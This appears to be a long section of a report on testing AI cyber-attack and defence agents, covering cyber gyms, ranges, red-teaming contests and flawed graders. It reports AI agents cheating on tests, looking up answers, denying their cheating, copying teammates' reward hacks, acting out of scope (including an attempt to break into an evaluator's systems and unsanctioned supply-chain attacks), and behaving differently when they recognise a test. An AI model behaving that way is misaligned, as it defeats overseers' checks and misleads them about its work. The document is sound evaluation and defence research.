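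An adaptive red team can also be too weak to expose a defender's flaws. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation*, combined a language model that sets the attacker's goals with a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses each action. They report that the combination was effective against a strong CAGE 4 defender, while language models alone could not sustain a multi-stage attack. A tester using only those language models might have concluded that the defender was safe. The largest of them had 70 billion parameters, so their failure is weak evidence of how a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra would perform.

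Tests of decoys need adaptive opponents too. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave an attack agent known signs of common honeypots and a rule for interpreting them. With this information, the agent identified 97 per cent of honeypots, compared with 19 per cent without it, and wrongly flagged the real service 0.7 per cent of the time. Both versions encountered the same clues at nearly the same rates, so the improvement came from the added knowledge. A decoy that fools an agent without this knowledge may therefore fail once someone adds a few paragraphs to the agent's instructions. The experiment tested only kinds of honeypot whose signs it had supplied, so it does not show that agents can recognise new kinds equally well.

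Wang, Zhao and colleagues then used Rouxii, running on GPT-5.4, to attack 15 applications protected by AgentSnare. Rouxii exploited none of them, and 77.6 per cent of the successes it claimed were based on decoy evidence, compared with 96.5 per cent for an unwarned agent using the same model. This is encouraging for AgentSnare, but Rouxii exploited only three of the applications when they had no defence, so AgentSnare had few exploits to prevent. Rouxii had also learned the signs of honeypots other than AgentSnare. A harder test would let the attacker study AgentSnare itself, practise against it and change its approach after each failure.

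## Does a good test result carry over to a real network?

Developers train defence agents in cyber gyms because real machines are too slow. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier project in which one run on a small virtual network took 20 to 30 minutes. At 20 minutes each, a million consecutive runs would take 38 years. A gym saves that time by replacing each machine with a few numbers, so a good score there applies to a simplified network. Researchers call the difference between that network and the real one the sim-to-real gap.

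*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 25 specialists, divides the gap between simulated and real networks in two. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap comes from how developers represent these as observations, actions, time steps and rewards. More realistic machines close only the virtualisation gap, so an agent could train on perfect copies of a hospital's computers and still do badly because its observations left out something it needed.

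### What a cyber gym leaves out

In CAGE Challenge 2, the attacker and the defender each choose one action per step without seeing the other's choice, and fixed rules decide the outcome when the actions conflict. For example, according to *cyborg_plus_plus*, the Alan Turing Institute's guide to the simulator, the attacker wins if it tries to take full control of a machine while the defender tries to remove the attacker, but the defender wins if it restores the machine instead. On a real network, the result would depend on which action finished first. A restore may take many minutes, and the attacker can keep working throughout. Hicks and colleagues recommend that gyms represent delays and overlapping actions, but they consider this an open problem.

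A gym can also give the agent better information than any real sensor could, such as a list of compromised machines copied from the simulator's internal records. Workshop participants called such inputs "magic" observations. CAGE 2 hides some things, but it always shows the defender a scan, and it shows most kinds of successful exploit 95 per cent of the time. The factory server is open to only one kind of attack, which the simulator always reveals. Data from the cyber range used by Nyberg and colleagues were much messier. Alerts about a machine sometimes arrived after the agent had cut it off, and some of the agent's commands never ran because the monitoring system's queue was full.

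Tests often leave out ordinary users too. CAGE 2 was designed to include simulated users who cause false alarms, but the competition's evaluation did not use them (Nyberg and Johnson, 2024, *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*). The later CAGE Challenge 4 puts a simulated user on every machine. According to its official description, *cage challenge 4*, the defenders lose points when a user can't work, for instance because an agent is restoring the user's computer.

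The software on each machine in CAGE 2 stays the same from run to run, while a real network gets updates and new laptops. The attackers follow fixed rules, and each game stops after at most 100 steps. A real intruder may wait months before acting, and an agent trained on short games can't learn about that. Hicks and colleagues suggest training attackers and defenders together so that each has to adapt to the other.

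### Thirteen machines, 52 bits and 145 actions

The CAGE 2 network has five office computers, three company servers, the defender's own machine, and four machines in the factory's part of the network. The agent receives four bits about each machine and can take eleven actions on it: examine, remove, restore, and eight kinds of decoy. It can also wait or monitor, and neither action targets a particular machine.

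observation = 13 × 4 = 52 bits

actions = 2 + (13 × 11) = 145

If the company buys one more computer, the observation grows to 56 bits and the list of actions to 156. A neural network trained before the purchase has 52 inputs and 145 outputs, so it cannot take in the longer observation and has no output for restoring the new machine. The developers have to build and train a larger one.

An agent can also fail on a new network of the same size. Bits 29 to 32 describe the factory server, and the agent learns to respond to those bits. If the machines are listed in a different order, an alarm about the factory server appears in different bits, and the agent may restore an office computer instead. Attack agents with fixed inputs have the same weakness. *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) describes agents that got stuck after irrelevant changes, such as discovering machines in a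 new order, even though the attack they had learned would still have worked.

### Changed networks and a clumsier attacker

Wolk and colleagues at Apple entered six agents in CAGE 2 and then tested them on three altered networks without retraining. The first alteration swapped the identities of four office computers, including their operating systems and the routes leading from them. The second swapped two company servers. The third left the machines unchanged but gave the attacker extra routes from the office computers to the servers. All three networks still had 13 machines, so the agents could run on them.

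The table gives total scores for four of the six agents. Each total is the sum of an agent's average scores against two attackers at three game lengths, and a perfect total is zero.

| Agent | Original network | Office computers swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of models that vote (second in the contest) | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| One model trained on a series of set-ups | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
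| One model with tuned training settings | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| Two models, one choosing the action and one the machine | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

The agent that scored best on the original network lost the most points when the office computers changed places, and fell behind two agents it had beaten. Wolk and colleagues think the server swap lowered scores so much because decoys work only on certain operating systems, so the agents were setting decoys that no longer applied. They also consider the swaps less likely in practice than the extra routes, since a company usually knows what its machines are but may not know every path between them. A simple rule of restoring machines scored −824 on the original network, far worse than any result in the table.

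They then made one of the attackers less efficient by letting it waste turns attacking machines it already controlled. As expected, the simple restoring rule did better against this attacker, improving from −192.6 to −175.2 over 100 steps. But five of the six trained agents did worse, and the voting group's score fell slightly, from −19.5 to −26.8. The agents had learned the behavior of particular attackers, and the less efficient one was harder for them because it was less predictable.

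### Agents that can handle a different network

Later researchers removed the fixed list of inputs. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) represents the network as a graph, with machines as points and connections as lines. The agent applies the same learned calculation to every machine, using information about that machine and its neighbours, and then scores the possible actions on it. A new machine adds another point to the graph and another set of scores.

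On the standard CAGE 2 game, their best agent of this kind scored −60.1, slightly worse than the contest winner's −54.6. When the researchers shuffled the order of all the machines, its score changed by less than 2 per cent. The score of a comparison agent that also used the graph but combined the results in a fixed order fell from −57.3 to −1,950.7, about the score of an agent acting at random.

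King and colleagues also slowed the attackers by making them do nothing half the time. The contest winner, which chooses a specialist for each opponent, misclassified the slowed exploring attacker as the one that heads straight for the factory server. In the worst case, its score was 1,982 per cent worse. As with the *Trident* results, an original score close to zero inflates the percentage, but a defender should not do worse at all against a slower attacker. The graph agent did about as well as before, or better.

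Network size still limits the graph agents. Adding or removing one machine usually made little difference to them, but adding eight office computers caused them real difficulty. In Yawning Titan, a version trained on 40 machines stayed close to perfect on networks of up to 50 machines but did worse on larger ones. In CAGE 4, where the network layout changes every run, the graph-agent entry came fifth and was the best that did not rely on hand-written rules.

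Other designs also help agents handle varied networks. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Symes Thompson, 2024) treats each machine as a separate item in a collection, which worked much better than a conventional neural network when training covered many layouts. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman, 2025) extends existing agents so that they can defend networks of different sizes without retraining. However, this flexibility may reduce performance. Nyberg and Johnson removed machines from the CAGE 2 network and found that agents using the graph could still defend it, but scored lower than agents trained specially for each version.

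Most of this work moves an agent from one simulation to another, but Nyberg and colleagues trained agents in a simulator and then ran them on their 37-machine cyber range. Removing up to three machines from the range did not significantly change any agent's score. This was a mild test, since none of the removed machines was on the focused attacker's route. Hicks and colleagues mention a British defence programme that, after a great deal of engineering, had some success moving an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and hardware.

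*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) trains an agent directly on an emulated network with real software, so the agent doesn't have to be transferred from a simulator. The agent learns to predict how the network behaves and does most of its practice on those predictions, which reduces the time it needs on the emulated machines. The emulated network still differs from a real one in having no real attackers or staff.

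### Attacks the defender could not see

A gym can also differ from a real network because of programming mistakes. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found a number of bugs in the CAGE 2 simulator, several of them in its core:

- Some successful attacks did not appear in the defender's observations, which made intrusions on certain machines much harder to detect.
- Only some kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for losing a machine.
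- Some actions did not work as intended. The simulator confused one decoy with another, for example, and the defender could not take down a third.

The Alan Turing Institute adds that the simulator reported every attempt to remove an intruder as a success, even when the intruder was still there. This may help explain why the winning agent made so many useless removals.

The contest's ranking is still meaningful because every entry faced the same faulty simulator, but the top entry may not have been the best defender. An agent might have gained points by neglecting a machine whose loss the simulator sometimes failed to penalise, which would be harmful anywhere else. Scores from the original and repaired versions can't be safely compared, because a newer agent's better result could come partly from the repairs. Emerson and colleagues do not report how much the contest scores would change.

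They also wrote MiniCAGE, the faster version that Bates and colleagues later used. Its scores closely matched the original simulator's for six pairings of attackers and defenders. This suggests that MiniCAGE reproduces the basic rules of the game, but the defenders followed simple fixed rules and didn't search for flaws as a trained agent does. Checking the original simulator against real machines would be more informative. Its developers once planned a matching network of virtual machines, but according to Nyberg and Johnson, they never released it and have stopped working on it.

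### ARENA

When an agent does worse on a new network, the score alone does not reveal why. Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, propose a test system with four parts that testers can change separately:

- The attacker part turns a documented campaign into a sequence of attack steps.
- The environment part builds a network on which that campaign is possible. It keeps whatever the attack requires, such as a type of operating system, and varies the rest, such as the layout or the monitoring software.
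- The agent part gives the defence agent a limited portion of the logs and requires a report in a set format.
- The policy part checks the agent's proposed actions against fixed rules before any of them can run.

The system then attributes lost performance to four causes. A schema failure means the agent's report does not follow the required data format. A grounding failure means the agent names the wrong machine, account or process, or one it cannot connect to the evidence it received. Budget exhaustion means the agent used more queries or text than its limit allows. A policy violation means the agent's plan breaks a rule, for instance by isolating an important server before collecting evidence from it. If a run has several of these failures, the system records them all and labels the run with whichever comes first in the order listed here.

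Barbieri and colleagues wrote out a ransomware attack as 11 events: five malicious steps, three harmless events that resemble them and three unrelated ones. They expressed the same events in three log formats. Elastic keeps the facts about an event in one document. Splunk also keeps them together but uses different field names. Osquery puts a program and its network connection in separate rows, linked by an identification number.

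The test used two simple rule-based agents. The basic agent reads each record separately, while the linking agent also joins records that share a number. Detection is the share of the five malicious steps that an agent flagged. Grounded detection also requires the agent to name the right process, or the right machine if no process was involved.

| Agent | Log format | Detection | Grounded detection | Over the reading limit? |
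|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Elastic | 100% | 100% | No |
| Basic | Splunk | 100% | 100% | No |
| Basic | Osquery | 100% | 60% | Yes |
| Linking | Elastic | 100% | 100% | No |
| Linking | Osquery | 100% | 100% | Yes |

The linking agent's results were the same with Splunk as with Elastic. With osquery, the basic agent still noticed the attacker moving to another machine and contacting an outside server, but it could not tell which process was responsible for either action. A defence agent with this problem would raise the right alarm but might then stop the wrong program. An ordinary detection score would not have shown the difference.

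Both agents exceeded the reading limit with osquery because the format spreads 11 events over 16 rows. Raising the limit did not change the grounded scores, so the limit did not cause the lost links. Both agents also flagged all three harmless lookalikes in every format, so 5 of their 8 alarms were correct. Adding more lookalikes produced more false alarms but did not change the basic agent's 40-point loss.

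This convincingly shows how to trace a loss to its cause, although the researchers built the basic agent without the one ability that osquery requires. They did not run the attack on live machines. They implemented only one policy rule and checked it on three prepared plans. They also designed a further test on a mobile-phone network but did not run it.

### Do language models transfer better?

A language-model agent reads text instead of a fixed row of inputs. If the hospital adds a server, the agent sees another name in the text, and it may already know what that kind of server does. Frydman and colleagues argue that language models therefore address the difficulty reinforcement-learning agents have in moving between networks. They cite an experiment by Rigaki and colleagues in which language models attacked simulated networks at least as well as specially trained agents, without training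 for each network. Frydman and colleagues' own system worked with real firewall and router software on networks of three sizes. They do not claim that its results would carry over to Windows computers or to other manufacturers' equipment.

An agent that can read a new format may still misinterpret it. Barbieri and colleagues also gave their 11 events to Claude Opus 4.8. It detected and correctly attributed all five malicious steps in the Elastic and Splunk formats, but only one of the five in osquery. The two rule-based agents detected all five in osquery. This was a single run, and it does not establish why Claude missed the other four steps. Claude exceeded the reading limit, but so did the linking agent, which made no such mistakes.

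Earlier evidence also suggests that good test results may not carry over. Models in OpenSec became less willing to act when the evidence lacked realistic details about its source, and attack agents that easily broke into well-known practice targets did much worse on newly released ones. Language models don't have the problem of fixed inputs, so a company can try one on its own network without retraining it, but it still has to test how well the agent will do there.

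### Changing one thing at a time

A transfer test starts with a set-up on which the agent does well, changes one feature and measures the loss:

transfer loss = score on the original set-up − score on the changed set-up

The loss is meaningful only if the scoring stays the same and the tester knows whether the change made the task harder for everyone. Nyberg and colleagues' experiment is a good example because they ran the same attackers with and without simulated staff. The table gives the average total cost against the focused attacker. Lower is better, so the loss is the increase in cost.

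| Defender | Without staff | With staff | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | −21 |
| Fixed rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 4,804 |
| Agent trained without false alarms | 6,307 | 13,205 | 6,898 |
| Agent trained with false alarms | 3,214 | 5,812 | 2,598 |

The loss from doing nothing hardly changed, so the staff did not make the attack more damaging. For the agent trained with false alarms, damage from the attack stayed at about 1,700, while the loss from its own defensive actions rose from 1,541 to 4,157, entirely because it disconnected more machines.

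A defender that does nothing also helps testers find faults in the range. For several rounds, the automated attacker was broken, and Nyberg and colleagues credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the mistake only when a defender that did nothing scored as well as the others. After that, they began each day by running the attacker without a defender. Throughout the evaluation, the agents also never saw one type of attack step because of a mistake in translating the alerts. An agent can therefore lose points on a new network because of a fault in the connection between the two.

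For the hospital, testers could begin by listing the same machines in a different order. The network is unchanged, so any consistent drop in the agent's score means that it depends on the machines' positions in the list. Testers could then add ten computers, change the log format, make the staff busier and slow the attacker, returning to the original set-up before each change. If they have the resources, they should also train a specialist agent on each changed version. If both agents do badly, the new task is probably harder, but if only the original does badly, it has failed to adapt.

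Testing one change at a time can miss problems that appear only when changes are combined. On Nyberg and colleagues' range, adding staff raised the better agent's cost by 81 per cent against the focused attacker but by only 11 per cent against the exploring one, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. A tester who had used only the exploring attacker would have concluded that ordinary staff activity hardly mattered. After testing each change alone, the hospital should therefore test several together, starting with the combinations it expects on an ordinary working day.

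## Which tests are used before deployment, and what can each detect?

Testers can choose from six main kinds of test. The cheapest is a list of questions, and the most realistic is a trial on the owner's live network in which the agent can only recommend actions. Each kind misses failures that another can detect.

### Questions and single tasks

A question set measures a language model's security knowledge by the share of questions it answers correctly. CAIBench, a collection of security tests, includes both knowledge questions and practical tasks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) cites CAIBench's finding that models score about 70 per cent on knowledge but only 20 to 40 per cent on multi-step attacks.

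A question set can quickly identify a model that lacks subject knowledge. It can't show whether an agent will forget a password, act outside its permitted scope or mistake an error message for success, because answering questions involves none of the tasks where these failures occur. Question sets also can't test reinforcement-learning agents that accept only coded network data as input.

A single exploitation task gives the agent one vulnerable program to attack. In CVE-Bench, for example, the agent must exploit a publicly known flaw and prove it by causing a particular effect on the target server, such as creating a file. A grading program repeatedly checks for that effect. The more recent Atomic suite from Irregular has 22 short challenges covering network attacks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading detection. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. This scoring is generous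 because an agent that succeeds once in many attempts gets the same credit as one that never fails.

These tasks are good at revealing missing skills and clumsy tool use. Testers can also catch false reports by comparing the agent's claim with the state of the server. But the tasks are too short to show whether an agent loses track of a long job.

Capture-the-flag tests also go out of date quickly. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, success rates on them rose from 6 per cent to over 75 per cent within twenty months. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93 per cent of Cybench, a set of 40 challenges taken from human contests, with one attempt at each. Once the leading agents solve nearly every challenge, a test can no longer show which agent is better.

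Harder tasks restore some of the difference, though their difficulty labels may not mean much for an AI system. Irregular's FrontierCyber has four levels:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Solving some hard tasks is therefore not enough reason for a client to trust an agent with all the easier ones.

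### How a range test works

AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges and later built its own cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

A typical range test goes like this:

1. The builders set up the machines, accounts and security controls. They may plant a route for the attacker or leave it to find one.
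2. They give the agent a starting point, a goal, a scope and a limit on time or text.
3. The agent works without help while the range records its commands and their effects.
4. The testers compare the records with the conditions for success.
5. They search the logs for cheating, out-of-scope actions and faults in the range itself.
6. They return every machine to its original state and start the next run.

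The simplest score is whether the agent solved the range, which is how AISI reported its results on Zero Energy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted the flags the agent captured on some ranges and the machines it fully controlled on others. These scores can differ because an agent might take over ten machines that hold nothing of value, or reach the payroll file after taking over only one.

Mamun and colleagues divided one of their two attacks into nine ordered tasks and chose a signal to confirm that each was complete, such as the agent running under a more powerful account. A language model compared the evidence with the signal and marked the task as met or unmet. If a task failed, the agent could try another method or end the run. The researchers also recorded retries and when the agent moved on too early, which helps show where it went wrong.

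score = tasks confirmed by their signals / all tasks

In this attack, the seventh task is to read a protected file, and the last two are to remove the attacker's tools and switch monitoring back on. An agent that stops after reading the file scores 7/9, or 78 per cent, although it has already done everything needed to steal the file's contents. A hospital worried about stolen records should therefore check which tasks the agent completed as well as how many.

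Constantin reports that AISI built the Zero Energy range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range is demanding, but it has no cloud systems or real users and is smaller than most company networks. Thesis9 points out that this gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. Because of the set-up error described earlier, the models also began much as if they already had a foothold. AISI plans to start some future runs outside the network and others inside it, so that it can test breaking in separately from moving around the network.

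Failure on a range can be misleading too. AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more text or different instructions.

### Why opposition matters

On a range with no defenders, an agent can set off alarms without consequence. Suppose one agent reaches the hospital's records in two hours and triggers 40 alarms, while another takes twelve hours and triggers one. If the range scores speed but not alarms, the first agent ranks higher, although a security team would probably have stopped it within minutes. *StealthBench* (2026) argues that existing tests measure what attack agents achieve but not how stealthily they do it.

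One remedy is to cancel any gains that the defender detects. *ZERO-APT* (2026) gives each round of an attack an evidence score. If the score reaches 75, the defender wins the round, the attacker's results don't count, and the blocked actions go on a forbidden list. Below 75, the attacker keeps the files and passwords it found. An agent caught stealing a password therefore has to continue without it, as it would if a real security team had noticed the theft and changed the password.

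Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the effect of opposition by running the same attacks with and without a defence agent. The table shows results with defenders running on Claude Opus 4.6. For the first two networks, it uses the most effective defensive strategy the researchers tried.

| Network | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 100% of flags captured | 0% |
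| 30 machines | 100% of flags captured | 0% |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines taken over | None |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 machines taken over | 45% fewer, at a third of the speed |

These April 2026 results show that an attack agent can have a perfect record on an undefended network and achieve nothing on a defended one. They don't show how much of the protection came from detecting the attacker. On the first two networks, the defenders spent the first 4 to 15 minutes of each hour-long session securing the machines, so they may have closed many of the routes before the agent could use them.

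Adding a defender to a range also doesn't guarantee real opposition, because the defender may not be good enough. When the researchers replaced Opus 4.6 with a smaller model, alias2-mini, as the defender in the company exercise, the smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster. But it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took control of 11 machines, the same number as with no defender.

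Counts of flags and captured machines also don't measure the disruption a defender causes, so testers need to add a measure of it, as Nyberg and colleagues did.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will stay challenging because attackers and defenders both improve as models do. This would keep the tests from going out of date, but it would make scores hard to compare over time. If an attacker captures half the flags this year and half next year, both sides may have improved greatly or neither may have changed. Keeping one old defender in the test would help distinguish these cases.

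### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, people try to make an agent fail. The testing company Gray Swan does this through public contests with cash prizes. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March 2026 that 464 people in one contest made more than 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models with planted text, and that every model failed at least once.

Contests like this can be scored by the share of attempts that succeed:

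break rate = successful attempts / all attempts

In a November contest covered by Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the attack success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3 per cent, an attacker who tried 500 times would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one success if attempts were independent.

The break rate depends on who takes part, so it is better for comparing models in the same contest than for predicting how often a real attacker would succeed. Red-teaming, like the adaptive attacks on trained defence agents described earlier, can find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks misses, but it can't prove that none remain. A contest that ranks models also provides little information about the software around them, such as the sandbox that kept Strix's key out of reach.

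### Trials in which the agent only recommends

An owner can test a defence agent before giving it control by connecting it to live alerts and letting it only recommend actions. Banstola and colleagues built a close example, an agent that could only investigate and report. They measured how often analysts reused its output, which doesn't show how often the agent was right.

A stricter trial would have analysts record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. Once a full investigation had established what happened, testers could calculate:

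wrong containment rate = recommended containment actions against harmless targets / all recommended containment actions

Such a trial exposes the agent to real staff, real software and the organisation's own log formats, so it is a good way to find false alarms that a range would never produce. It is much less useful for finding missed attacks, since few attacks are likely to happen during the trial and people may also overlook some of them. Because the agent's actions aren't carried out, the trial also can't show their effects, such as how an intruder would react when a computer is isolated.

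Attack agents such as PentestGPT can also work with a person carrying out each step. But the person may quietly correct the agent's mistakes, so a good result doesn't show that the agent could work alone.

### Leaked answers and faulty graders

An agent may pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a language model to search its old test logs for such cases, then had people check the apparent successes.

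CAISI found that agents with internet access had looked up other people's solutions to Cybench challenges. GPT-5 succeeded this way three times and o3 once. CAISI had also accidentally left one answer in a configuration file, where agents found it. Blocking internet access would have prevented the lookups, but it doesn't help if an answer is left in the test files or the model has already seen it in its training data.

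CVE-Bench's grader accepted some attacks that did not use the intended flaw. One task asked the agent to exploit a flaw that would trap the server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success because it checked only whether the server was down. Five models passed at least one of the 15 tasks in CAISI's version without using the intended flaw, and several models found the same loopholes. The benchmark's developers have since released a version that closes some of them.

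CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its tests but attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and none guessed correctly. A success rate would not count these attempts, although they suggest what an agent might do when a shortcut works.

### How often do agents cheat?

AISI counts an action as cheating if the agent breaks the rules or leaves the task's scope to reach its goal by a shortcut. Every model it tested for cheating in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods, as well as ability, affect cheating.

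Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked models about their actions, the models did not consistently admit to trying to cheat, and they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI uses a language model to monitor runs but says the monitor may miss cases, and staff also read the logs before publishing capability results.

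Agents can take extreme measures when a task is impossible. One of AISI's tasks was unsolvable because of a set-up error, and the agent wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. AISI's security alerts caught the attempt, which did no damage. A test that recorded only whether the agent completed the task would have missed this behavior.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, allows a broader comparison. The figures are the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios:

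| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that the four open-weight models tested, whose files anyone can download, scored between 16.6 and 44.1 per cent. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom scores is far too large to be chance.

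Gray Swan describes the scenarios behind these rates as "ordinary tasks", so the rates don't measure how often agents cheat on hacking tests. It lists the test under loss of control, which it treats separately from security, and its overview doesn't include the number of scenarios that concern security. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is relevant to a defence agent with permission to wipe machines, but only indirect evidence of what an attack agent would do when it can't find a way in.

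Tests of single agents may also understate how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 per cent copied a cheat that had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A company that plans to deploy a team of agents should therefore test the whole team.

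Testers can make cheating easier to measure by planting shortcuts themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to computer tasks, and a program can detect when an agent takes one, so testers don't have to rely on a person or a language model to interpret the logs. The hospital's testers could similarly leave a fake answer file outside the agent's scope and record whether the agent opens it. An agent that ignores the file might still take a shortcut nobody planted, so testers would have to keep reading some of the logs.

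### Agents that recognise a test

If an agent realises that it is in a test, its score can change in either direction. It may follow the rules more carefully because it expects to be watched, or take more risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulated internet, described earlier, whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake.

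In September 2026, AISI used language models to simulate entire cyber evaluations, including the outside world, so that agents could break the rules safely. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. This is a useful warning about the newer model, but part of the difference could exist because one model was better at recognising the simulation, and none of the rates can be applied directly to real networks.

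Defence agents may also respond to signs that they are being tested. In OpenSec, for example, models acted less readily when the evidence looked less realistic, so an agent could seem restrained in a crude simulation and then overreact on a live network.

Reading the agent's reasoning isn't enough to detect this, since it may not mention what influenced a decision. A better check is to run the same scenario twice. One version could use obviously artificial names and empty folders, and the other could have believable names, old files and a history of staff activity:

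effect of realism = failure rate in the realistic version − failure rate in the artificial version

A large difference in either direction would mean that the artificial test is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. A small difference is less informative, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

### Does the test set-up change the result?

Settings unrelated to an agent's skill can also affect its score. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) investigated this for a network of government testing bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the cybersecurity work.

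The cybersecurity group ran two openly available models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 capture-the-flag tasks. It then changed one setting at a time. The choice of test had by far the largest effect on the results. With the standard instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5 per cent of attempts on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5 and 8.2 per cent. A reported success rate therefore means very little unless the test is named.

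The other settings had smaller or less consistent effects:

- **Temperature** controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its words. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 made Model E try more than twice as many different actions on Intercode, but its score fell by 39 per cent. Model F hardly changed. The report's closing summary swaps the two models' names, but its detailed results consistently show the drop for Model E.
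- **Text limits** made little difference. Model E reached its limit in about 81 per cent of failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens solved almost nothing more. It was mostly repeating itself.
- **Tools and instructions** had no significant effect on success overall. When the researchers removed a tool, the agents usually found another way to do the same thing, but used far more text.
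- **Repeated attempts** mattered because results were inconsistent. Model F solved 57 per cent of the Intercode tasks in some attempts and failed them in others, and Model E did so for 49 per cent. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

These results may not apply to stronger agents. The two models were far behind Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 93 per cent on Cybench, and an agent that makes steady progress could benefit much more from a higher text limit. Seah and colleagues recommend trying different settings on a few tasks before each full evaluation.

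Some failures were the testers' fault. One Intercode task named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agents could not download a file they needed, and both models failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. The agents could often have worked around these faults, but testers should still confirm that each task is solvable before blaming the agent.

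Automated judges introduce errors of their own. In the work on fraud and leaks, two language models marked the same runs as human reviewers, and the researchers measured how often they disagreed:

discrepancy rate = runs on which the judge and the human disagree / runs that the human could mark

The denominator excludes runs that people could not mark, for instance because of a technical fault. The automated judges had to pass or fail every run, so a testing team that relied on a judge alone would include its verdicts on runs that people could not mark.

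Results also depend on what the judge is asked to look for. In the cybersecurity work, an automated scan found an invented solution in a large minority of Intercode runs. A separate analysis, which counted any false or unjustified information, gave a figure of 72.7 per cent. Both figures may be right, but a client who saw only one could get a very different impression of the agent.

### Matching failures to tests

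The table matches each main failure with the test most likely to reveal it. For several failures, the best test is a modified version of one of the six kinds.

| Failure | Most revealing test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks a necessary skill | Single exploitation tasks with recent flaws | Share solved by the intended method |
| Loses track of a long task | Cyber range without defenders | Steps confirmed by the range's records |
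| Falsely reports success | Single task with the flaw removed | Share of runs that still claim success |
| Favours certain actions or targets without good reason | Many runs on several different ranges | The agent's choices against how well each one works |
| Gives reasons that did not affect its decision | Repeated runs with one piece of evidence changed | Whether the decision changes too |
| Acts against harmless machines or accounts | Range with an attacker and simulated staff, then a recommendation-only trial | Wrong containment actions and the disruption they cause |
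| Goes beyond its scope | Sealed range with a tempting forbidden target and no permitted route | Runs with an attempt, including blocked ones |
| Attracts a defender's attention | Range with a competent active defender | Gains the agent keeps after detection |
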